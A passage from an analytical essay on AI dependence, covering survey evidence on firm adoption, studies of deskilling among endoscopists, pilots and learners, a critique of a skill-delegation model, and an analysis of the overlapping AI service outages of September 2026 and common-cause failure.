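There is good evidence that many firms have changed little. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had affected earnings, about the same as a year before, although more of them were scaling it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and describe adoption at most firms as "widespread but shallow". These firms mainly pay for subscriptions, which they can usually cancel without stopping work.

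Flat earnings are weaker evidence than they seem, however. If every insurer uses AI to cut costs and competition forces them all to cut prices, none earns more, yet none can afford to go back. Changes in procedures and staffing are better evidence. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 6% of respondents that gained most from AI said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it, compared with about a quarter of the rest. Only 14% said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce in the past year. But manual coverage can fall even if the workforce stays the same size, because the workload may have grown, and none of these surveys compares workload with workforce.

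de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, put the question of withdrawal to individuals. They asked 119 software practitioners to imagine arriving at work to find their usual language models unavailable. In their written answers, 45 expected to be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect. Another 19 gave answers that the researchers classed as overreliance, such as putting off work until the model came back. The participants weren't a representative sample, and people may misjudge a day they have only imagined.

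These answers also concern one person's day, while a team may have promised its customers a pace of work that is only possible with AI. One participant expected little trouble because Google and Stack Overflow would still be there, but Stack Overflow is in decline, which may make it less useful for questions about newer software.

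## How delegated skills are lost

The insurance office's figures were based on each clerk still being able to settle ten claims a day by hand. After two years of only checking drafts, the clerks may no longer be that fast. If lack of practice cut the number to eight, six clerks would cover 24% of the load instead of 30%, so the office's fallback would shrink even if no more staff left.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why such losses tend to show at the worst moment. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer runs the process and a person takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but loses the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

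An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects. The feel for when and how much to adjust fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the computer may handle the controls like a beginner. Such operators can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

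Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge added that operators gain a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace experience. They also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

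A slower problem was that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors would never have it. An organisation can be equally helpless in an outage whether its staff have lost a skill or never learned it, but researchers need different evidence for each. They have to test the same people before and after they start using AI to show that a skill was lost, and compare learners who had AI with learners who didn't to show that it was never learned. The remedies also differ, because someone who once had a skill can usually regain it faster than a beginner can learn it.

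### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared their unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence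 interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this study, so other possible causes of the lower rate matter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra workload may have lowered the rate.

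That objection is weaker than it looks, because the doctors may not have done more colonoscopies in total. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the study didn't count screening examinations, so other colonoscopies may have just replaced them. But the suspension raises another problem, because the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

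In the three months after AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with it, down from 28.4% without it before. Either the patients had changed, or the doctors had lost more skill than AI could make up for. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards lost skill, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. They still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

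The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. More ordinary results tend to follow an unusually good three months, whatever equipment the doctors use. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change. Replying to letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), the Polish team said it had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed trials.

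*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for the mix of patients, that final rate was no different from the rate at the start.

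The trial found no loss of skill, but it couldn't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. Among the less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results can both be right. The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian trial tested doctors after AI was no longer available, so the loss may be temporary. Most of the Norwegian doctors did dozens of unaided examinations in the last phase, which would have given them time to recover. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have delegated much, which would have made them unlikely to lose skill. AI didn't improve their detection, and some doctors found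 its sound signal disturbing.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have had autopilots for far longer than doctors have had AI, so aviation ought to supply better evidence. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises some of it, reporting that airline pilots may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight, and that 38% to 44% failed basic simulator tests of situational awareness (knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing). But there are no earlier figures to compare these with. Park and colleagues assume that nearly all the pilots would once have passed, since they had mastered the tasks in training.

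According to the same summary, pilots kept their ability to handle the controls, which they still used on every flight, but lost some of the mental skills that cockpit computers had taken over. This would fit Bainbridge's argument well. However, one of the two papers cited for it is Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles*, and according to its subtitle, automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. The Polish colonoscopy team also cites this paper as evidence that automation has weakened manual flying. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that a few minutes of hand flying are enough to keep that skill intact.

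### Skills that never form

In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions. According to Park and colleagues, those with unrestricted access then scored 17% lower than other pupils in an exam without AI. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* adds that the pupils with unrestricted access had done better during practice, and that a version of the tool with safeguards for learning largely avoided the harm. That version gave hints instead of answers.

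These pupils learned less than others did, rather than losing a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar result for professional software engineers using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those without it, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and weren't significantly faster.

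Screen recordings suggest that how the engineers used AI affected how much they learned. Those who engaged with its answers kept most of their learning, while those who delegated the work to it learned less. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the ones who engaged may already have been more interested in the library.

For students, the trade can be more favourable in the short run. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI with 26 who didn't. On one task, the students with AI took 5.9 minutes on average and the others took 11.4. Immediately after the session, 48% of those with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in, compared with 85% of the others. They also did worse on the retention quiz overall, both then and later. Some of the difference may come from having spent half as long on the work,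 and a student who used the saved minutes to study might have caught up.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI during a learning session did better on a later test without it than students who hadn't. The session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but the advantage was still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations when rule-breakers were excluded, depending on how rule-breaking was defined.

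*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* credits this result to Contractor and Reyes and attributes its difference from the others to how students used AI. The gains went mainly to students who asked AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Trials with 1,222 participants found something similar. AI improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

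In most of this research, people chose what to ask for, so the results can't prove that asking for hints protects learning. The school experiment is better evidence because the software determined whether pupils got hints or answers.

A detection tool may also work more like a hint, since it shows a trainee where to look. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so one unusually able trainee could have skewed the result.

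Performance with AI is a poor guide to what people can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who were weaker at puzzles may have been more likely to ask, so the difference doesn't show that AI made them worse. But their scores while using AI overestimated how well they would do alone. An employer who saw only those scores would have overestimated how well its staff could work if the AI became unavailable.

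Selection also makes the largest study harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the study associates with AI use was correlated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two international contests that forbid AI. The study's explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. If so, an employer could tell the two groups apart with a test taken without AI, even if their AI-assisted work looked the same.

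### A model of skill and delegation

Experiments like these last from an hour to a few months, so they can't show what happens to a profession after decades of delegation. Park and colleagues tried to work this out with a model. Their inspiration was *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has only about 580 genes left of some 4,300, because the aphid provides what the lost genes used to. One equation describes how a person's skill changes:

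dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is the person's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of the task delegated to the AI system. The term before the minus sign is learning, and α sets its speed. It includes the factor 1 − D because people learn only from the work they do themselves. The factor H + ε means that learning builds on existing skill, and ε = 0.01 lets someone with no skill start learning. The factor 1 − H slows learning as the person approaches full competence. The term after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with both the person's skill and the share delegated.

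Suppose α and β are both 0.05 and a person has a skill of 0.8. If they delegate 10% of the work, learning adds about 0.007 per unit of time and forgetting removes 0.004, so their skill improves. If they delegate half, learning adds 0.004 and forgetting removes 0.02, so their skill declines.

A matching equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI system's capability on the same scale as H. The K − H part of the equation makes delegation grow when the system is better than the person and shrink when the person is better, at a speed set by γ. The factor D(1 − D) slows the change when almost none or almost all of the work is delegated. The rest is social pressure of strength δ, which makes delegation grow faster when other people delegate more. D̄ is the average delegation across everyone, much like the share of colleagues who accept answers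 unchecked in Biswas's simulation.

The two equations form a loop. A person who delegates more gets less practice and loses skill, which makes the AI system look better by comparison and encourages more delegation. The loop also works in reverse, since a person who is better than the system delegates less, practises more and improves further. When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0) or have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1).

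### The tipping point

Between the two stable states lies a saddle, a point where the forces balance but where a small push sends the person towards one state or the other. Without social pressure, delegation stops changing when the person is exactly as good as the AI system, so H = K. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting. Putting K in place of H in the first equation and solving for D gives the saddle's position:

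H = K

D = α(K + ε)(1 − K) ÷ [α(K + ε)(1 − K) + βK]

With α = β, ε = 0.01 and K = 0.5, the top of the fraction is 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255 and the bottom is 0.255 + 0.5 = 0.755, so D is about 0.34. A person who is as good as this system will drift towards complete dependence if they delegate more than 34% of the work, and will recover full skill if they delegate less. The limit falls to 13% at K = 0.85 and to 5% at K = 0.95. It is lower for better systems partly because a person who matches one has little left to learn, and so gains less from each hour of practice.

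Social pressure makes the limit stricter. If δ equals γ, the saddle for K = 0.85 moves to a skill of about 0.92 and a delegation of about 0.07. Slower forgetting relaxes the limit. Park and colleagues set β at 0.6 times α in their simulations, which would put the limit at 0.20 for K = 0.85 without social pressure. They estimate β from school test scores at 0.3 times α, which would put the limit at 0.33.

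Each simulation followed 100 artificial workers for 200 steps, with 50 runs at each of 50 values of K. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues call the steepest point of this drop, near K = 0.85, a critical threshold. They name the effect the "enrichment paradox" after a result in ecology, where extra food for a prey species can destabilise both the prey and its predators.

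The threshold at 0.85 doesn't follow from the two equations alone. In the equations, if simulated people start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2% of the work, their skill stays near 1 for every K below 1. A description of the bifurcation diagram in the paper's supplement confirms this. The 100 workers started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of the work, so an AI system with K = 0.85 was already better than most of them. Park and colleagues attribute the early drop to random fluctuations that push workers past the saddle, but the starting point presumably also matters. The simulations also include a setting for how many kinds of task AI can do, which is in neither equation.

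### What the model was fitted to

To estimate how quickly people forget, Park and colleagues took one result from each of four fields and calculated the value of β that would reproduce it:

| Field | Decline | Time | Forgetting rate β | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Pupils with GPT-4 against pupils without it |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | The same doctors before and after AI, with different patients |
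| Finding one's way | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month | A correlation between GPS use and spatial memory |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | The share of pilots who failed a simulator task |

Some value of β will match any single measured decline, so matching one doesn't test the model. The fit would have been just as good if the Polish doctors had lost 5% or 50% of their detection rate. The paper acknowledges this, and says the comparison is valuable because one set of equations works across four fields. But the fits use simple exponential decay, which leaves out the learning part of the equation and the loop with delegation, so these four results can't support either the saddle or the two stable states.

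Three of the four figures also measure something other than a decline in anyone's skill. The pupils never had the skill they failed to show in the exam, so their result is better evidence about α than about β. A correlation between GPS use and memory can't be converted into a loss of 30%. And if 38% of pilots fail a task, the average pilot hasn't necessarily lost 38% of the skill, since many may have narrowly missed the pass mark.

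PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, provides a longer series. Park and colleagues fitted the skill equation to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. They report that the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation with only three parameters, but concede that this can't establish a cause. The average across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so more than half of the fall came in a period that included the pandemic. Park and colleagues also note that the decline is smaller than the model predicts, and count this as support too, arguing that calculators and similar tools are harmless.

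No data support the threshold so far. Park and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis derived from the model, and suggest testing whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves and whether it fails to recover when AI is removed. They also calculate K for real systems by dividing the systems' benchmark scores by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and the later models they list are at 0.94 or above. If benchmark scores were a good measure of K, the collapse should be under way in any field where people forget quickly and delegate freely. The colonoscopy and learning studies found moderate losses at most, though they were too short to rule out a later collapse.

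### Would the loss be permanent?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. They reason that a person with no skill learns at a rate of only αε, so recovery takes about 1/(αε), or 2,000 units of time when α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

But learning speeds up as soon as some skill returns. At H = 0.1, the equation makes it about ten times as fast as at H = 0. If people stop delegating completely, so that D stays at 0, the time to get from no skill to a level H has an exact formula:

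time = ln[(H + ε) ÷ (ε(1 − H))] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

For H = 0.5, this gives a recovery time of about 4.6/α, or 92 units when α = 0.05, less than a twentieth of the 2,000 units given in the paper's supplement for the same case. A sensitivity analysis in the main text gives 77.8 units, which agrees with the formula if people start with a skill of 0.01. Recovery time depends only weakly on ε. If ε were ten times smaller, recovery would take 6.9/α, or 50% longer.

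In the model, continued delegation therefore prevents people from regaining a skill. A person with no skill who has access to a good AI system has good reason to keep using it, so D stays near 1 and learning never starts. Someone who did practise, but stopped at a skill of 0.5 while the system was at 0.9, would start delegating again and lose what they had regained. Without social pressure, they would have to keep practising until they surpassed the system, which may never happen if the system keeps improving.

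Recovery can still be far too slow to help in an outage. If one unit of time is a week, 92 units are almost two years, and few organisations could go without an important function for that long. If a department has only three weeks to restore a function, a skill that takes two years to relearn does not count as a fallback under the test used for optional and obligate reliance.

### Compulsory practice

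Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Aviation has adopted a milder version, with two safety alerts from the US Federal Aviation Administration recommending more manual flying when the workload is low, according to Park and colleagues. For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods with AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and recording separately how well doctors perform with and without it.

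In the simulations, compulsory practice helped a good deal but left people far from full competence. With K = 0.9 and no rule, average skill ended at 0.159. It ended at 0.218 when workers had to do 10% of tasks unaided, 0.305 at 20%, and 0.528 at 40%. Random AI failures had a similar effect, because they forced people to practise. According to the paper's introduction, a 20% rule preserves the majority of human capability, but 0.305 is less than a third of full skill, though almost twice the result without a rule.

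No one knows how much practice real people need to keep a skill. In the three months after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without it, well above the proposed 20%. If their skills did decline, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. But the apparent decline may have been caused by a change in patients, in which case the model's estimate for colonoscopy has no basis.

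The kind of practice probably matters as well as the amount. An insurance clerk who settles a few simple claims by hand each month stays familiar with the forms, but gets no practice with the complicated claims that a long outage would also bring. Bainbridge recommended simulators for rare events and training in general strategies for unforeseen faults, which no one can rehearse. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience in normal work. Simulation has another advantage in medicine because, if AI does help doctors find adenomas, switching it off for practice gives some patients a worse examination.

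### The reply that freed time builds other skills

van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every lost skill as damage. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths could take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel, or to judge which growths matter. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

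This may well happen, but the Polish study can't show it because it has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or how thoroughly they exposed its lining. Missing growths is still a known harm, since a lower detection rate is associated with more cancers after the examination.

Park and colleagues tested the objection by giving their simulated workers two skills and a fixed amount of time. When AI took over one skill and workers spent all the freed time on the other, their average skill ended slightly higher than before. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed, however workers spent the freed time. The collapse follows from the assumption that people delegate whatever AI does better. Workers who value a skill for its own sake, or whose employer pays them to keep it, would behave differently.

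An average across skills is also the wrong measure of whether people can manage without AI. Being excellent at judging growths doesn't help a doctor with growths that nobody has found. But losing the ability to do long division has done most people very little harm, because someone whose calculator breaks can borrow another within minutes. A hospital that wants to be able to work without its software therefore has to identify the skills its doctors would need in an outage and pay for them to practice those skills, even when they have better uses for the time.

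## How failures spread through shared providers and infrastructure

How much a hospital should spend on practice in working without its software depends partly on how often the software fails and whether another supplier's product would still work when it does. On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI providers had overlapping outages.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

Anthropic began investigating errors in several Claude models at about 6:25 am Pacific Time, according to status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Grok, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), failed within minutes. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, followed at 7:43 am.

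| Pacific Time | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | Errors on several models | Down | No reported fault |
| 7:43 | Errors on several models | Down | Some users locked out |
| 8:25 | Errors on two models | Down | First fault fixed, incident still open |
| 9:16 | Recovered | Down | Recovering |
| 9:55 | Recovered | Down | Recovered |
| 10:07 | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |

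In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, the time from ChatGPT's first fault to Claude's recovery. A customer of all three was probably without a working service for less time. OpenAI fixed the first fault after 34 minutes, although a second period of errors followed, and most Claude models were working again by 8:25.

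People who used none of the three directly could still lose a tool that relied on them. Cursor, a coding program that runs on several companies' models, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

### Confirmed causes and a guess

SpaceXAI attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line, according to 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. The summary adds that SpaceX acknowledged that the outage also affected companies that rent its computers, including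 Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic attributed Claude's errors only to "an infrastructure issue" (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026). The company rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). A problem there is the most likely cause of the errors, because Claude and Grok failed almost together and SpaceX itself reported an effect on Anthropic. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which might explain why some Claude models kept working.

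An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, telling reporters that a routing error, a fault in how the system directs traffic, had locked some users out of ChatGPT and Codex. Xinhua reports that the outage lasted from 7:43 to 8:17. The big cloud companies reported no downtime that day, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, so no obvious common supplier links OpenAI's failure to the other two.

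Some people on X guessed that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. An outage at one service can overload another in this way. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that the AI search engine Perplexity ran out of capacity because of a surge in requests on a day in June 2024 when ChatGPT was down. The order of events in September also fits the guess, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. But OpenAI fixed the routing error while Grok was still down and Claude still had errors, so displaced users should still have been arriving. A surge may have contributed to the second period of errors, or prompted a change that caused the first, but there is no public evidence for either.

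### Counting outages from user reports

Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how often AI services fail. Ookla, which measures internet performance, used US data from Downdetector, where people report problems with online services. The data cover 471 days up to mid-April 2026 and contain 3.72 million reports about four AI services and two cloud services. Ookla counted a major disruption day whenever a service drew more than ten times its normal daily number of reports. The AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

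A day can qualify because of one bad hour, so Claude's 39 qualifying days don't mean it was down for 39 days. User reports also can't be used to determine how long a fault lasted or what share of requests failed. The threshold is relative to each service's usual number of reports. A service that normally gets 50 reports a day needs just over 500 to qualify, while one that normally gets 2,000 needs over 20,000. Claude's count may therefore partly reflect a low starting point and rapid growth in its number of users.

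People also sometimes report the wrong service. Reports about Gemini rose sharply on 3 September, but Google never confirmed a general outage. The totals also depend on who visits each tracker's website, so a large outage can look trivial on one tracker alone. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT that day, its highest total for the service in over a year. Pulsetic, another tracker, received at most 11 reports an hour about OpenAI's services and at most 185 an hour about Claude (Pulsetic, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026).

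Users also cannot tell which part of a service has failed. Ookla lists six parts: the application, the software that coordinates the models, the cloud, the login system, the network that delivers content, and traffic routing. If a request needs all six and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the request succeeds 0.999⁶ = 99.4% of the time. The service is then down for about 52 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for each part.

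Ookla's figures allow a rough estimate of how often two services would fail on the same day by chance. Claude had disruptions on 39 of 90 days and ChatGPT on two, so if their failures were independent, they would be expected to share about 0.9 bad days in that period (2 × 39 ÷ 90). Failing on the same date is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, while failing within minutes of each other, as Claude and Grok did, is much stronger evidence.

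### Why a second provider helps less than it seems

Companies often sign up with a second AI provider so they can switch if the first one fails. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

The calculation changes if there are common-cause failures, which are single events that disable several components counted on to back each other up. If p is the share of time each provider is down, and c is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then:

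both down ≈ c × p + [(1 − c) × p]²

The first term is the downtime from common causes, and the second is the chance that separate failures coincide. With p = 1% and c = 0.1, this gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. Both providers are down together for nine and a half hours a year, about eleven times as long as before, although nine-tenths of each provider's downtime is still independent of the other's.

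Adding a third provider hardly helps if all three share the same common causes of failure. Joint downtime then can't fall below 0.1%, however many providers the customer adds. If failures were independent, a third provider would cut it from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Reducing c, the share of downtime due to common causes, from a tenth to a fiftieth would lower the joint downtime of two providers to about 0.03%. A customer may therefore gain more from finding out where its second provider's computers are than from adding a third provider.

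Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't judge how concentrated their risks are when several providers fail and nobody establishes why. AI companies also rent computers from their rivals. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google both have contracts for SpaceX's computers that could run into 2029. A company that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup was relying on two competing products, but Claude's maker was renting computers from Grok's.

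The switch between providers can also fail. Ticong points out that software written for one provider's model needs instructions prepared in advance for handing work to another. Without them, engineers have to redirect the work during the outage. If the switch fails one time in 20, it adds 1% × 5% = 0.05% to the downtime, five times the total for two independent providers with a perfect switch.

### Tight coupling

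In the formula, a common cause is a single event, such as a power cut, that affects both providers directly. Failures can also spread from one part of a system to the next. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow began with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and described two properties of systems that make this spread more likely.

Perrow argued that systems with two properties will eventually have serious accidents whatever their operators do. The first is complex interaction, which means that parts affect each other in ways that operators didn't plan for or can't see. The second is tight coupling, which means that processes can't wait, steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in equipment, supplies or staff. A chemical plant is tightly coupled because a reaction won't stop while the staff work out what has gone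 wrong, whereas a university is loosely coupled because a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

An OpenAI outage on 23 July 2026 had both properties. OpenAI (2026) explains that during routine network maintenance, an infrastructure provider's system mistakenly included extra devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. ChatGPT and other services began to fail at 7:44 am Pacific Time. Engineers moved traffic elsewhere, and the provider had restored the connection by about 11:26. The provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then activated in other regions and blocked legitimate requests. Full recovery took until 2:26 pm.

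The protection system, which existed to keep services running, caused the second wave of failures. OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered it, but a rush of diverted or returning traffic can look like an attack. Perrow warned that safety devices can cause accidents by adding unexpected interactions. OpenAI (2026) also reports an incident on the night of 2 June in which ChatGPT users had trouble logging in and Codex wrongly rejected requests as too frequent.

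The Memphis outage looks more like a simple lack of spare capacity. SpaceX's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, according to people familiar with the sites, so a single fault could stop a whole cluster of computers. 杨 reports that new managers are adding backup power and cooling and requiring more tests before a data centre opens, which will probably slow construction.

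Other researchers have challenged Perrow's pessimism by pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credit constant training and staff who are allowed to stop an operation when they see a problem. Evidence cannot easily settle the dispute, because a system without an accident so far may be well run or just lucky. OpenAI's response to the July outage fits both views. The company plans to spread services over more regions, which adds slack, and to practise recovering from the loss of a region.

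### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) calculated exactly how much damage a simplified system can take before it collapses, which Perrow's theory doesn't specify. Their motivating example was Italy's blackout of September 2003. On their account, power stations shut down and disabled parts of the communication network that controlled the grid, which led more power stations to shut down.

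In the model, every power station depends on one control server, and every server depends on one station. To keep working, a station or server must also stay connected to the largest group in its own network. Suppose some stations fail at random. The servers that depend on them stop, which cuts other servers off from the largest group, so those stop too. The stations that depend on these servers then fail, which may cut off more stations and cause more servers to stop. The cascade ends when no more stations or servers fail.

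For large networks with randomly placed links, the share of stations still working at the end, S, satisfies:

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

Here p is the share that survived the initial failure, and k is the average number of links each station or server has within its own network. The expression in brackets is the chance of being connected to the main group. The formula squares it because a station needs that connection in its own network and, through its server, in the other. For a single network, the same formula applies without the square. With k = 4, the results are:

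| Stations that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until 75% of its stations have failed. The interdependent pair seems to withstand the loss of 38% but collapses when it loses 39%. With k = 4, a core of less than about 31% can't hold together in both networks, so the system has no stable state with a core between 31% and zero. An operator who watched the first 38% fail and extrapolated from the damage would badly underestimate the danger.

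Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) later showed that the collapse is gradual rather than abrupt if few enough stations and servers rely on the other network. A more basic objection is that the original 2010 model includes the harm from losing a connection but none of the benefits of having one. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali and colleagues (2017) used more realistic simulations of power grids, in which a communication network also helps operators contain a failure. In all but the most extreme case, connecting the grid more closely to the communication network made the grid less vulnerable.

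### How well AI services fit the model

AI services fit one half of the model well. Their data centres need electricity and network connections, and losing a power line can stop an AI model, as happened in Memphis. Failures mostly don't spread from AI services back to the infrastructure they depend on. Grok's failure, for example, didn't cut off anyone's electricity. That could change if grid operators came to need AI, or if engineers needed an AI model to repair the service that runs it. OpenAI's coding tool went down along with ChatGPT, but there is no evidence that this slowed the repair.

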